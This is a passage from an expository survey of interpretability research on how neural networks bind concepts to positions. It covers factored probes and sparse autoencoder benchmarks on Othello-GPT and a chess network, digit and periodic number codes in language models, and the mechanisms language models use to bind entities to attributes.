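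Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each of the three states, and a linear map M. The map turns the network's activation vector h into a table B = M(h), whose size depends on the lengths of r and f. The score for state c on square s is then

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

This is the unbinding operation, with learned vectors for the square and the state. The probe picks the state with the highest score. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of these vectors.

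For example, let the state vectors be (−1, 0) for empty, (1, 1) for the current player and (1, −1) for the opponent. Suppose multiplying B by the vector for D3 gives (0.9, −1.2). The scores are −0.9 for empty, 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 for the current player and 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 for the opponent, so the probe classifies D3 as holding an opponent's disc. In this example, the first number separates occupied squares from empty ones and the second separates the two players. The main axes of the state vectors that Lee and colleagues fitted correspond to the same two distinctions.

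A second version also splits each square into a row and a column. It learns eight row vectors u, eight column vectors v and three state vectors f, and M produces a three-dimensional table T. The score for state c in row i and column j is the inner product of T with uᵢ⊗vⱼ⊗f꜀. D3 and D4 then share one of their two vectors, as do D3 and E3.

The table compares these probes with ordinary linear probes on activation vectors with 512 entries. The last two rows show linear probes that Lee and colleagues compressed after training by keeping only the largest components of their weights (a truncated singular value decomposition).

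| Probe | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 192 separate directions | 98,304 | 99% |
| Square vectors of length 52, state vectors of length 2 | 56,582 | 99% |
| Row and column vectors of length 8, state vectors of length 2 | 65,670 | 99% |
| Linear probes cut to 80 components | about 56,000 | 85% |
| Linear probes cut to 120 components | about 84,000 | 99% |

The row-and-column probe in the table is large enough to copy any set of linear probes, so it is less of an achievement than it seems. If each of the 64 squares has a vector of length 64 with a single 1 in it, multiplying B by the vector for D3 picks out a row of B that no other square uses, and M can set that row to any values. Each row has only two numbers, but these are enough for three states, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change which is highest or the probabilities that the probe assigns. Any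 64 linear probes can therefore take this form, whether or not their directions have anything in common. The door-code grid, with one unit per digit and one per place, had the same freedom. Eight row vectors and eight column vectors of length 8 also give every square its own pair of numbers. Lee and colleagues confirm that the fitted row vectors are nearly perpendicular, as this explanation predicts.

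Using square vectors restricts the directions only if the vectors have fewer than 64 entries. With 52 entries, at least twelve of the square vectors must be weighted sums of the others. If the vector for D3 were halfway between those for D2 and D4, for example, the direction for "D3 is occupied" would have to be halfway between the corresponding directions for D2 and D4, and so would the direction that separates the two players' discs on D3. Separate directions for 192 pairs would not be restricted in this way.

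This restriction is weaker than the saving in parameters suggests. A third of the linear probes' 98,304 parameters are redundant, because only the differences between the three scores matter. The factored probe has 56,582 parameters, only 14% fewer than the 65,536 that remain.

Lee and colleagues included the compressed linear probes to check whether any compression would do as well as the factored probe. At the same size, the compressed probes scored 85% and the factored probe 99%, which suggests that not every compression would. But the comparison favours the factored probe, because they trained it to predict the board, whereas the compression only keeps the weights close to the originals. The factored probe can also use 52 × 2 = 104 directions in activation space, compared with 80 for the compressed probes. A fairer control would be a low-rank linear probe of the same size, trained directly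 to predict the board.

### What the controls show

Lee and colleagues ran two further controls to test whether the structure comes from the network. In the first, they assigned an unrelated random vector to each of the 192 square-state pairs and represented each board by the sum of the 64 vectors for its squares' states. In the second, they trained a probe on boards whose squares had random, independent states. Most of these boards could never occur in a game. The probes in both controls also reached 99% accuracy.

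A factored probe decodes the random code almost perfectly, even though that code is a table of concept-at-position pairs with no shared parts. The factored probe's accuracy on Othello-GPT is therefore not evidence that the network represents squares and states as reusable parts. McCoy and colleagues found much the same with letters, where a fitted tensor product matched a memorized table until they withheld pairs from the fit.

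The controls do differ from Othello-GPT in the geometry of the square vectors. For Othello-GPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board, and most of the others are in the same row, column or diagonal. For both controls, far more of the nearest neighbours are unrelated squares. Lee and colleagues also grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart they are, and used each group's average cosine similarity to predict the similarity of every pair in it. These averages explain 54% of the variance in similarity for Othello-GPT, 24% for the random code and 3% for the impossible boards. So real games alone produce some board-like geometry, because neighbouring discs tend to be related, but less than half as much as the network does.

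This comparison needs the controls because the fitted vectors are not unique. If the square vectors are stretched or skewed, their similarities change, but M can compensate so that every score stays the same. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found the same freedom in the state vectors. Its factored probe reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for linear probes, but changing the random seed moved the angle between the probe's state vectors from 131° to 105° without changing its accuracy. Any single angle or similarity therefore depends partly on chance in training, so the difference between 0.54 and 0.24 is more convincing than either number alone.

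The geometry seems to show that the network represents squares as places on a board and not as 64 arbitrary labels. It's weaker evidence that D3 has the same vector in all three states, because a table of pairs could also give similar vectors to neighbouring squares. Withholding pairs would again be a more direct test. A researcher could fit the probe without any boards on which the opponent holds D3, then check whether it can identify such boards by combining the vectors for D3 and "opponent".

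### Editing squares and recovering the linear probes

To change a square, Lee and colleagues replace one outer product in the table B, which changes B by rₛ(f_new − f_old)ᵀ. They use the pseudoinverse of M to convert this into a change in activations, which they add at every layer. To change several squares, they add up the changes. They tested this on 1,000 games by flipping or removing discs and comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors fell nearly to zero, even with several edits at once.

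These edits are good evidence that the network uses what the probe reads. But they don't favour the factored description, since adding the ordinary linear directions worked about as well. Lee and colleagues also tried a range of edit strengths for each test case, so the results show that an effective strength exists, but not that the same strength works in every case.

The experiment by Cao and colleagues changes the input rather than the activations. They took 1,000 positions where one legal move flips exactly one disc and another legal move leaves that disc alone. The factored probe's reading of that disc after one move differed from its reading after the other by about 14 logits (units of log-odds) on average, a very large gap. Each pair of games is identical up to the last move, so the difference must come from that move, and the probe does seem to follow one disc on one square.

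The linear probes can also be recovered from the factored one. For each square and state, Lee and colleagues multiply M, rₛ and f꜀ to get a single direction in activation space, then compare it with the direction of a separately trained linear probe. With square vectors of length 64, the two directions are almost identical, as they should be if the factored probe only rewrites the linear ones. With length 56, they are still very similar. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that linear directions may be projections of a more structured representation. But the directions could also match because two accurate probes trained on the same labels tend to find similar directions, however the network represents the board.

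Lee and colleagues claim only that the linear directions can be factored, not that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and states. They also point out that a researcher must know in advance which structure to look for. Their method only reads information out, whereas McCoy and colleagues rebuilt whole activations in their work with letters, so a factored probe can succeed even if the activations contain a great deal that the formula leaves out.

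The evidence so far suggests that Othello-GPT represents each square's state separately instead of storing whole boards, and that its representations of the squares have a geometry resembling the board's. We don't yet know whether it has one reusable vector for "opponent".

### Board states as an answer key for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find features for the squares without any labels, but in most networks nobody knows which features it should find. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using board games. They trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess network that had the same architecture and had learned from 16 million human games. They used only activations from just before white's move, so "current player" always meant white.

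They scored each SAE in two ways, both using the F1 score, which combines precision (how often a feature is right when it is active) with recall (the share of relevant boards on which it is active).

- Coverage looks for a single feature that matches each pair of a piece and a square, such as "white knight on f3". It takes the best F1 score that any one feature achieves for each pair, then averages over all the pairs.
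- Board reconstruction lets features work together. It first finds the pairs that each feature predicts with at least 95% precision in one set of games. In new games, it marks a pair as present whenever any of its features is active, and calculates the F1 score for the whole board.

The best scores were:

| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
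| SAE on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The high reconstruction scores show that most of the board can be recovered from the SAE's features, but the lower coverage shows that often no single feature represents a single piece on a single square. Suppose a feature is active only when the current player holds both D3 and D4, and is active on 35% of the boards where the player holds D3. As a detector for D3, it has perfect precision but a recall of 0.35, so its F1 score is 0.52. A few such features, each for a different combination, could still reconstruct D3 on every board. Karvonen and colleagues designed the reconstruction score with features for common configurations of pieces in mind.

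The Othello coverage scores for SAEs may be too low. Cao and colleagues noticed that the scoring code divides by all 192 square-state pairs but never scores the 64 for empty squares, so even a perfect SAE could score only 128/192 = 0.667. If the published 0.52 has this problem, the corrected score is 0.78. The linear probes' 0.99 is above this maximum, so it must come from a different calculation. The gap between SAEs and probes would then be about half as large as it looks.

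Reconstruction scores can also overstate how much of the board an SAE's features represent. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), chess reconstruction reaches 0.52 at layer 1 if the score includes pieces on their starting squares, even though probes find little information about the board at that layer. An SAE can correctly reconstruct a rook on a1 without any feature that tracks the rook, because the rook is so often there.

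Researchers have used the two scores mainly to compare SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096, although the usual measures, which don't need an answer key, didn't distinguish them. But in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), five designs, including a new one that learns features at several levels of detail, had similar peak scores on the chess network. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on Othello-GPT, each with about 220 active features at a time, and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. The scores can therefore differ sharply between some designs, though the two comparisons used different games, designs and numbers of active features.

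Low coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE has failed, because the network may not represent the board square by square at that layer. Karvonen and colleagues chose the list of pairs themselves and acknowledge that it may omit important features. They also found chess features that aren't tied to any one square, such as one that is active when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board.

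*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, starts from the SAE features of a network that plays on a 6 × 6 board, instead of from the squares. For each feature, it looks for a decision tree that uses known facts about the game to predict when the feature is active. In the first layer, 35.8% of features have a tree with an F1 score above 0.99, but in the last layer only 6.8% do. The thesis attributes most of the unexplained features to gaps in the list of game facts, rather than to decision trees being too simple. A tree can combine facts about several squares, so even a feature with a near-perfect tree may not represent a single state of a single square.

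## The digits of a number in language models

Decimal numbers are an everyday example of a combinatorial code. The concepts are the ten digits, and the positions are units, tens, hundreds and so on. Many language models never receive a number's digits separately, so they have to infer them, as Othello-GPT had to infer the board from a list of moves.

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a learned vector for each. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has one token for every number from 0 to 999. The tokens for 347 and 342 are simply two different entries, and nothing in the input shows that the numbers share two digits. Any digit structure in the model's vector for 347 must therefore come from training. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so it receives 347 as 3, 4 and 7 and has to combine them. (The order of the numbers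 in an expression such as 7 − 4 is a separate problem, which McCoy and colleagues approach by editing whole expressions through TPRs.)

### Reading a digit from an angle

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. They also asked the model for the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If the model compared magnitudes along a line, it should have been most accurate when the hundreds differed.

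They then trained a circular probe for each position. The probe is a linear map from the activation vector to two numbers, and training pushes its output for the digit t towards the point (cos 36t°, sin 36t°). The ten digits are thus spaced around a circle like the hours on a ten-hour clock. To read a digit, one takes the angle of the output, divides by 36° and rounds. With made-up outputs for 347, this gives:

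| Position | Probe output | Angle | Angle ÷ 36° | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | (−0.35, 0.88) | 111.7° | 3.10 | 3 |
| Tens | (−0.80, 0.50) | 148.0° | 4.11 | 4 |
| Units | (−0.25, −0.90) | 254.5° | 7.07 | 7 |

Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes correctly identified every digit in 91% of test numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for digits in most bases other than 10 scored 20% or less, so the method does not work for just any base. The result also rules out the possibility that the models represent each whole number with an unrelated vector, because the probes could not then have worked on numbers left out of their training.

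A single circular probe for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva take this as evidence against a code for magnitude, but the comparison is unfair because 2,000 values on one circle are only 0.18° apart. An error of 5° would shift the reading by about 28 numbers, but it would not change the reading of a decimal digit, whose ten values are 36° apart.

A circular probe can also succeed when the digits don't lie on a circle. If each digit had its own perpendicular direction, a linear map could still send the ten directions to ten points on a circle. Levy and Geva's editing experiment is a better test. They reversed the part of the activation that lies in one probe's plane. This should turn the circle halfway round and add 5 to the digit, so an edit to the tens should change 347 to 397. They also had to magnify this part 19 times. The model then gave exactly the intended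 number for 15% of edits to the hundreds, 10% to the tens and 15% to the units, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half of the answers were close, for example with the edited digit off by one. The circles therefore have some effect on the output, but the model probably represents the number in other forms too, or had already passed it on before the edit.

### A number at several periods

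Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a number by its magnitude instead of its digits. They used nine terms to fit three language models' activations for the numbers 0 to 99. One term is the number a itself, and the others are the cosine and sine of 360° × a/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. T is the period, because the angle makes a full turn every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the code a generalized helix.

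To test the helix, researchers ran a model on an addition problem, replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number, and measured how much the score for the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, it rose by 7.21 with the helix and by 8.34 with the real activation for the different number. Nine principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, gave a rise of 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but it failed when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting.

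The helix is an incomplete account of numbers. It did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. GPT-J's activations also jump at 100, so the fit covers only one- and two-digit numbers.

Circles make addition tolerant of small errors. On a circle of period 10, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the angle for 5, the last digit of 15. This loses the carry, so the model also needs the longer periods. By contrast, when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along a line that fit GPT-J's vectors almost perfectly, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

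Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence of such a code. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but linear probes for the last digit did no better than chance on its vectors. On the transformer's vectors, the probes scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The peak at period 10 measures how far apart the average vectors for the ten last digits are. Vectors for numbers ending in 7 can still overlap with those for numbers ending in 8 if they are scattered widely around their average.

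Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the original frequencies. The transformer's peaks remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Digits therefore become readable because of the contexts in which numbers appear, not just because some numbers are more common than others.

### Telling digits from periods

The two accounts agree about the units, because the last digit is the number's place on a circle of period 10. They differ about the tens:

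| Number | Circle for the tens digit | Circle of period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | 144° | 147.6° |
| 347 | 144° | 169.2° |
| 349 | 144° | 176.4° |
| 350 | 180° | 180° |

A digit probe can't distinguish a circle that encodes only the tens digit from a circle with period 100. Rotating the period-100 circle back by 16.2° puts every number within 16.2° of the angle for its tens digit, so rounding to the nearest digit's angle always gives the right digit. A pure tens-digit circle also explains about 97% of the variance of a period-100 circle.

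GPT-J's errors also do little to show whether the model represents digits separately or places the whole number on circles of different periods. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, which could result from a misread tens digit or from a small error on the period-100 circle when the shorter periods are right. Levy and Geva's half-turn is ambiguous in the same way, since adding 5 to the tens digit and adding 50 on a circle of period 100 both turn 347 into 397.

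A more informative edit would change only the units digit of 341 from 1 to 9. If the model stores each digit separately, the result should be 349. If a period-100 circle still points to 41, the result should be 339, the number ending in 9 that is closest to 341. Levy and Geva made only half-turns, and Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the whole helix at once, so neither study made this comparison.

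In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for periods. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, although it represents the months on a circle of period 12 and could have found the answer by moving six steps around it.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the activation from one question into another. They first learned which small set of directions carries the answer in each task. When they copied the activation along those directions from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the months questions, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into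 a months question, produced February.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Each responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, and accuracy on questions about months with offsets of up to twelve from 81% to 37%. Silencing only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours. The neurons with short periods therefore seem to refine a rough answer given by those with longer periods.

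The neurons with periods of 20 and 50 are hard to explain if the model represents each digit separately. A neuron with period 20 responds alike to 14 and 34 but differently to 24, so its activity depends on both the units digit and whether the tens digit is odd.

The same small group of neurons contributes to ordinary sums and to questions about months, weekdays and hours. Probes trained only on sums could also steer the answers to the other questions, but the steering had to be ten times as strong and failed on some prompts. In the copying experiments, the weekdays fitted the pattern only if Monday counted as 5, which Feucht and colleagues could not explain. They studied one model and mainly the point where it forms the sum, so the vector for 347 itself might still hold separate digits.

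### Digits on a prism

Digits can also form a different shape when each has its own token. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. Accuracy was below 1% when they trained the models on questions and answers alone, but 100% when training began with written-out intermediate steps that were gradually removed.

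In the successful network, the final activations for the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of the other. A digit's place on its pentagon depends on its remainder after division by 5, so 7 is directly across from 2. The neighbours of 7 on its pentagon are 1 and 3, whereas on Levy and Geva's circle they are 6 and 8. Each digit is therefore a combination of one of two parities and one of five remainders.

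Bai and colleagues support this by fitting six periodic terms, which explain 99% of the variance in the final activations and 84% in the input vectors. However, six terms, one of them a constant, would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random values, so the 84% is weaker evidence than it looks.

The network also partly marks which digit is which by magnitude, as the onion code does. An attention head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the hundred possible outputs form a large copy of the digits' shape with a small copy around each corner. Bai and colleagues found such nested patterns. With equal weights, 3 and 7 would give the same output as 7 and 3, but the order doesn't matter when multiplying them.

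Models with one token per digit can also arrange the digits in shapes other than a prism. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that in Gemma, Google's open model, the digits form clusters that take on a circular layout in the deeper layers.

### What ten separate directions miss

A linear probe with one direction per digit can identify digits arranged on a circle. If each direction points towards its digit, a 7 scores 1 for "7", 0.81 for "6" and "8", and −1 for "2", so the highest score identifies the correct digit. But the ten directions lie in a single plane, and a researcher who treats them as independent features will misjudge the effect of changing one.

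Suppose the researcher tries to change a digit to 7 by adding the "7" direction at full strength. If the digit was a 6, the result is halfway between 6 and 7. If it was a 2, the two vectors cancel and no digit is left. The direction would seem to work for some digits and not others, although all ten are encoded in the same way. Describing the digits as a list of directions also leaves out the fact that a 36° rotation adds 1 to any digit. Circles like this are a simple case of the shared structure that Lee and colleagues suspect underlies the linear directions in Othello-GPT.

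In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the activations for days, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B lie along curves. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changes the output probabilities smoothly. Strengthening a single feature can push the activation off the curve, which they suggest is one reason such edits often fail.

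However, a network may not use every shape that a researcher finds in it. Llama represents the twelve months as a circle at the token for the month, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already done the addition in base 10.

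## Entities and their attributes in a prompt

A prompt can create its own positions, unlike the units place, which exists in every number. In "Ann lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?", the concepts are the cities and the positions are "Ann's city" and "Bob's city". Researchers call Ann and Bob entities, and their cities attributes. A permanent vector for Rome as Bob's city would be of little use, because Bob may live in Oslo in the next prompt. The model has to work out who lives where from the prompt and keep those pairs in its activations.

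### A tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. An ID consists of two vectors, one for the entity and one for the attribute, and the model adds them to the vectors for the words:

| Token | Activation |
|---|---|
| Ann | e(Ann) + p₁ |
| Paris | a(Paris) + q₁ |
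| Bob | e(Bob) + p₂ |
| Rome | a(Rome) + q₂ |

To say where Bob lives, the model finds the city whose ID matches Bob's. A transformer has a separate vector for each token, so each sum contains only one word and one ID. Adding all the words and IDs into a single vector would lose the information about which ID belongs to which word, which is the binding problem again.

If this account is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt could not measure q₁ and q₂ separately, but they estimated the difference d = q₂ − q₁ by averaging over 500 prompts, which cancels out the particular attributes. Adding d to the activation for Paris gives a(Paris) + q₂, so Paris now has the tag that matches Bob's. Subtracting d from the activation for Rome gives a(Rome) + q₁.

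They tested this on LLaMA 30B with prompts that named a country for each person and asked for the capital. The table shows how often the answers still agreed with the original text:

| Tags swapped | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attributes | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Entities | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. One vector d works for every attribute, which is better evidence of reuse than the single-letter edits in the small networks. If the model had an unrelated vector for each country in each pair, the average difference would not turn "France in the first pair" into "France in the second pair".

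The tags also work across tasks. With three pairs per prompt, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from other prompts. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.80 with tags from prompts about favourite fruits and 0.71 with tags from prompts about coloured shapes, compared with 0.33 by chance.

One exception is a multiple-choice task in which the model Tulu 13B had to track which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Copying the activations at the end of the option's word and the space after it from one prompt to another was almost enough to change the letter the model chose, even though these tokens were the same in both prompts. The option's activation therefore seems to contain the letter itself, not just a matching tag.

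### Order of mention

The binding ID experiments don't show what distinguishes one tag from another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags differ largely by order of mention. Their prompts placed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activations for the boxes lie along a direction in the same order as the boxes appear in the prompt. When they moved the activation for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. The steps don't match the list exactly, since a third step gave the map again and a fourth skipped to the fifth object.

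The direction encodes the order in which things are mentioned, rather than simply how far into the text a token is. Adding filler words at the start of a prompt shifts every token without changing the order of the boxes, and this had almost no effect on the activations' values along the direction. The order was also still encoded when the text mentioned the objects and boxes without putting one in the other, so the encoding doesn't depend on whether they belong together.

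A text can also give each entity several attributes, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found that the activations for such attributes in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B form a rough grid. An attribute's position combines the entity's number on one axis with the relation's number on the other, like the row and column of an Othello square. For example, Jose's current city is in the cell for the second entity and second relation. Shifting an attribute's activation out of its cell lowers that attribute's score as the answer.

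It is less clear whether different subjects share one grid. Dai and colleagues fitted a projection to one kind of text and found that it often did worse on another, though shifting the activations improved it. But their formula allows a different shift for each cell, which could align the two sets of cells even if they were arranged very differently. Relations with similar meanings also have similar positions in the grid, so the grid isn't purely a numbering scheme.

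### Two other ways to find the answer

Order of mention works well for two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that models combine it with two other mechanisms for longer lists.

The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question. When asked where Bob lives, the model retrieves the city paired with "Bob", wherever it is in the list. This requires the activation for Rome to contain information about Bob, which is possible because Bob comes before Rome and attention in these models can use only earlier tokens.

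For the same reason, the lexical mechanism can't answer "Who lives in Rome?", because Bob's activation can't contain anything about Rome. The reflexive mechanism instead uses a pointer to Bob, which the model stores at Rome when it reads the list. When "Rome" appears in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and uses it to find Bob.

In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts that separate them:

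| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the activation at the last token of prompt 2 into prompt 1, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model's new answer shows what it took from the copied activation:

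- "second in the list" gives jam
- "Ann" gives ale
- a pointer to pie gives pie
- nothing gives tea

The model could also answer "pie" because the activation already contains the word itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in prompt 2 to "cod", which isn't in prompt 1. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So the activation at the earlier layer contains a pointer that works only if its target is in the prompt.

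### Why order alone fails

In Gemma 2 2B, order of mention largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that matched none of the mechanisms came from groups close to the one indicated by order. The order signal is therefore imprecise in the middle and seems to give a rough position, such as "around tenth". Linear probes also confused the middle groups with each other, increasingly so as the list grew.

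The number of entities matters more than the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the 20-group list, the results changed little.

The lexical and reflexive signals are sharper and help the model choose among neighbouring groups. The model relies mainly on the reflexive signal if the answer comes first in its group and on the lexical signal if it comes last.

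Gur-Arieh and colleagues put all this into a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by order, by the name and by the pointer. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on p, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. They fitted the weights to 70% of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and kept the rest for validation and testing. The table shows how similar the formula's probabilities were to the model's, where 1 means identical:

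| Formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without order | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Order only, blurred | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Order only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chance for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

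The contrast that Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasize, between 0.95 on average for the full formula and 0.44 for exact order, makes order look worse than it is. Allowing the order signal to be imprecise raises the score for order alone to about 0.76, so more than half of the gap comes from assuming that the model can count exactly. The experiment also makes the order, name and pointer signals conflict. When order agreed with either of the other two, Gemma consistently chose the group they agreed on.

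The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. But Enouen and Galhotra (2026) found in *Shifting Mechanisms* that the balance between the three mechanisms depends on the architecture. They studied rotary position encoding, which makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens. They compared 13 models that use it in every layer with nine hybrids that vary it between layers. All 13 relied more on order, relative to the other two mechanisms, than any of the hybrids did. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, order's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in a small Gemma 4 model.

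These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined small models that differed only in their attention layers. In one, the layers that can attend to the whole text had no position encoding. A linear probe identified an item's place in a list of 20 in 82.7% of cases in this model, compared with 94.8% in the model with rotary encoding in every layer. The probe for the object paired with the item was about 99% accurate in both models.

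The model with the weaker order code was much better at finding several values at once, scoring 80.8 against the other model's 35.0. It was worse at picking one key out of four similar ones, scoring 57.4 against 84.6 when the keys shared two of their four words. Looking things up by content seems to work less well when the contents are alike.

### Reusable positions and stored names

The order code is one of the clearest cases so far of reusable positions, because the same few tags apply to people, boxes and fruits, and a researcher can change the tag without changing the word. The evidence rules out a code that stores only whole combinations, and the results of the tag swaps are hard to explain if every attribute has a separate vector in every pair.

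We know less about the lexical code. In it, the position of Rome is "goes with Bob", which resembles the neighbour roles that fitted the letter networks poorly. Learning a separate vector for every pair of city and name would lead to the explosion of primitives that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. The model could avoid this by building the position from its ordinary vector for Bob, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole activations, so their experiments don't show whether it does. A test would be to estimate the change from "goes with Ann" to "goes with Bob" on some cities and apply it to others, keeping the order of mention fixed.

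The model also does not seem to collect everything about an entity in one place. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), prompts gave colours to two entities. At one entity's token, its own colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other entity's. The study concludes that the model rereads a pair from its source when a question requires it.

### How binding develops during training

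Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs of 17 lines. The first 16 lines assign values, as in k = 2, j = k and w = j, and the last asks for the value of one variable. To find w, the network has to go from w to j, from j to k and from k to 2, and ignore the other lines. It learned this in three phases:

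| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | Answers with a digit, almost at random |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | Favours digits from the first two lines |
| 34,000–105,400 | rises above 99.9% | Follows the chain of variables |

The shortcut in the second phase works so often because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. At the end of training, the network still sent a digit on the first line straight to the last token in many programs, and it followed the chain mainly when the shortcut would fail.

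Wu and colleagues then examined the activation at the end of each line and found 10 directions that predict the variable's value and 26 that predict its name. Swapping only the value directions changed the answer as intended in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. This network therefore seems to keep names and values in separate, reusable parts of the activation, even though a variable's name is content rather than a position in a list.

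Whether a network learns to use binding IDs depends heavily on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on lists of two pairs followed by a question. Swapping the binding IDs changed the answer in 100% of cases when any token could be an entity or an attribute in training. This fell to 44% when each token always had the same role, and to 23% when there were only five different tokens. A small vocabulary allows few combinations, so reusable parts are less useful to the network.

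A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also reached 100%, so attention isn't necessary. Li and Webb don't yet know how the perceptron implements the binding.

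## Sentences, sums and code in large language models

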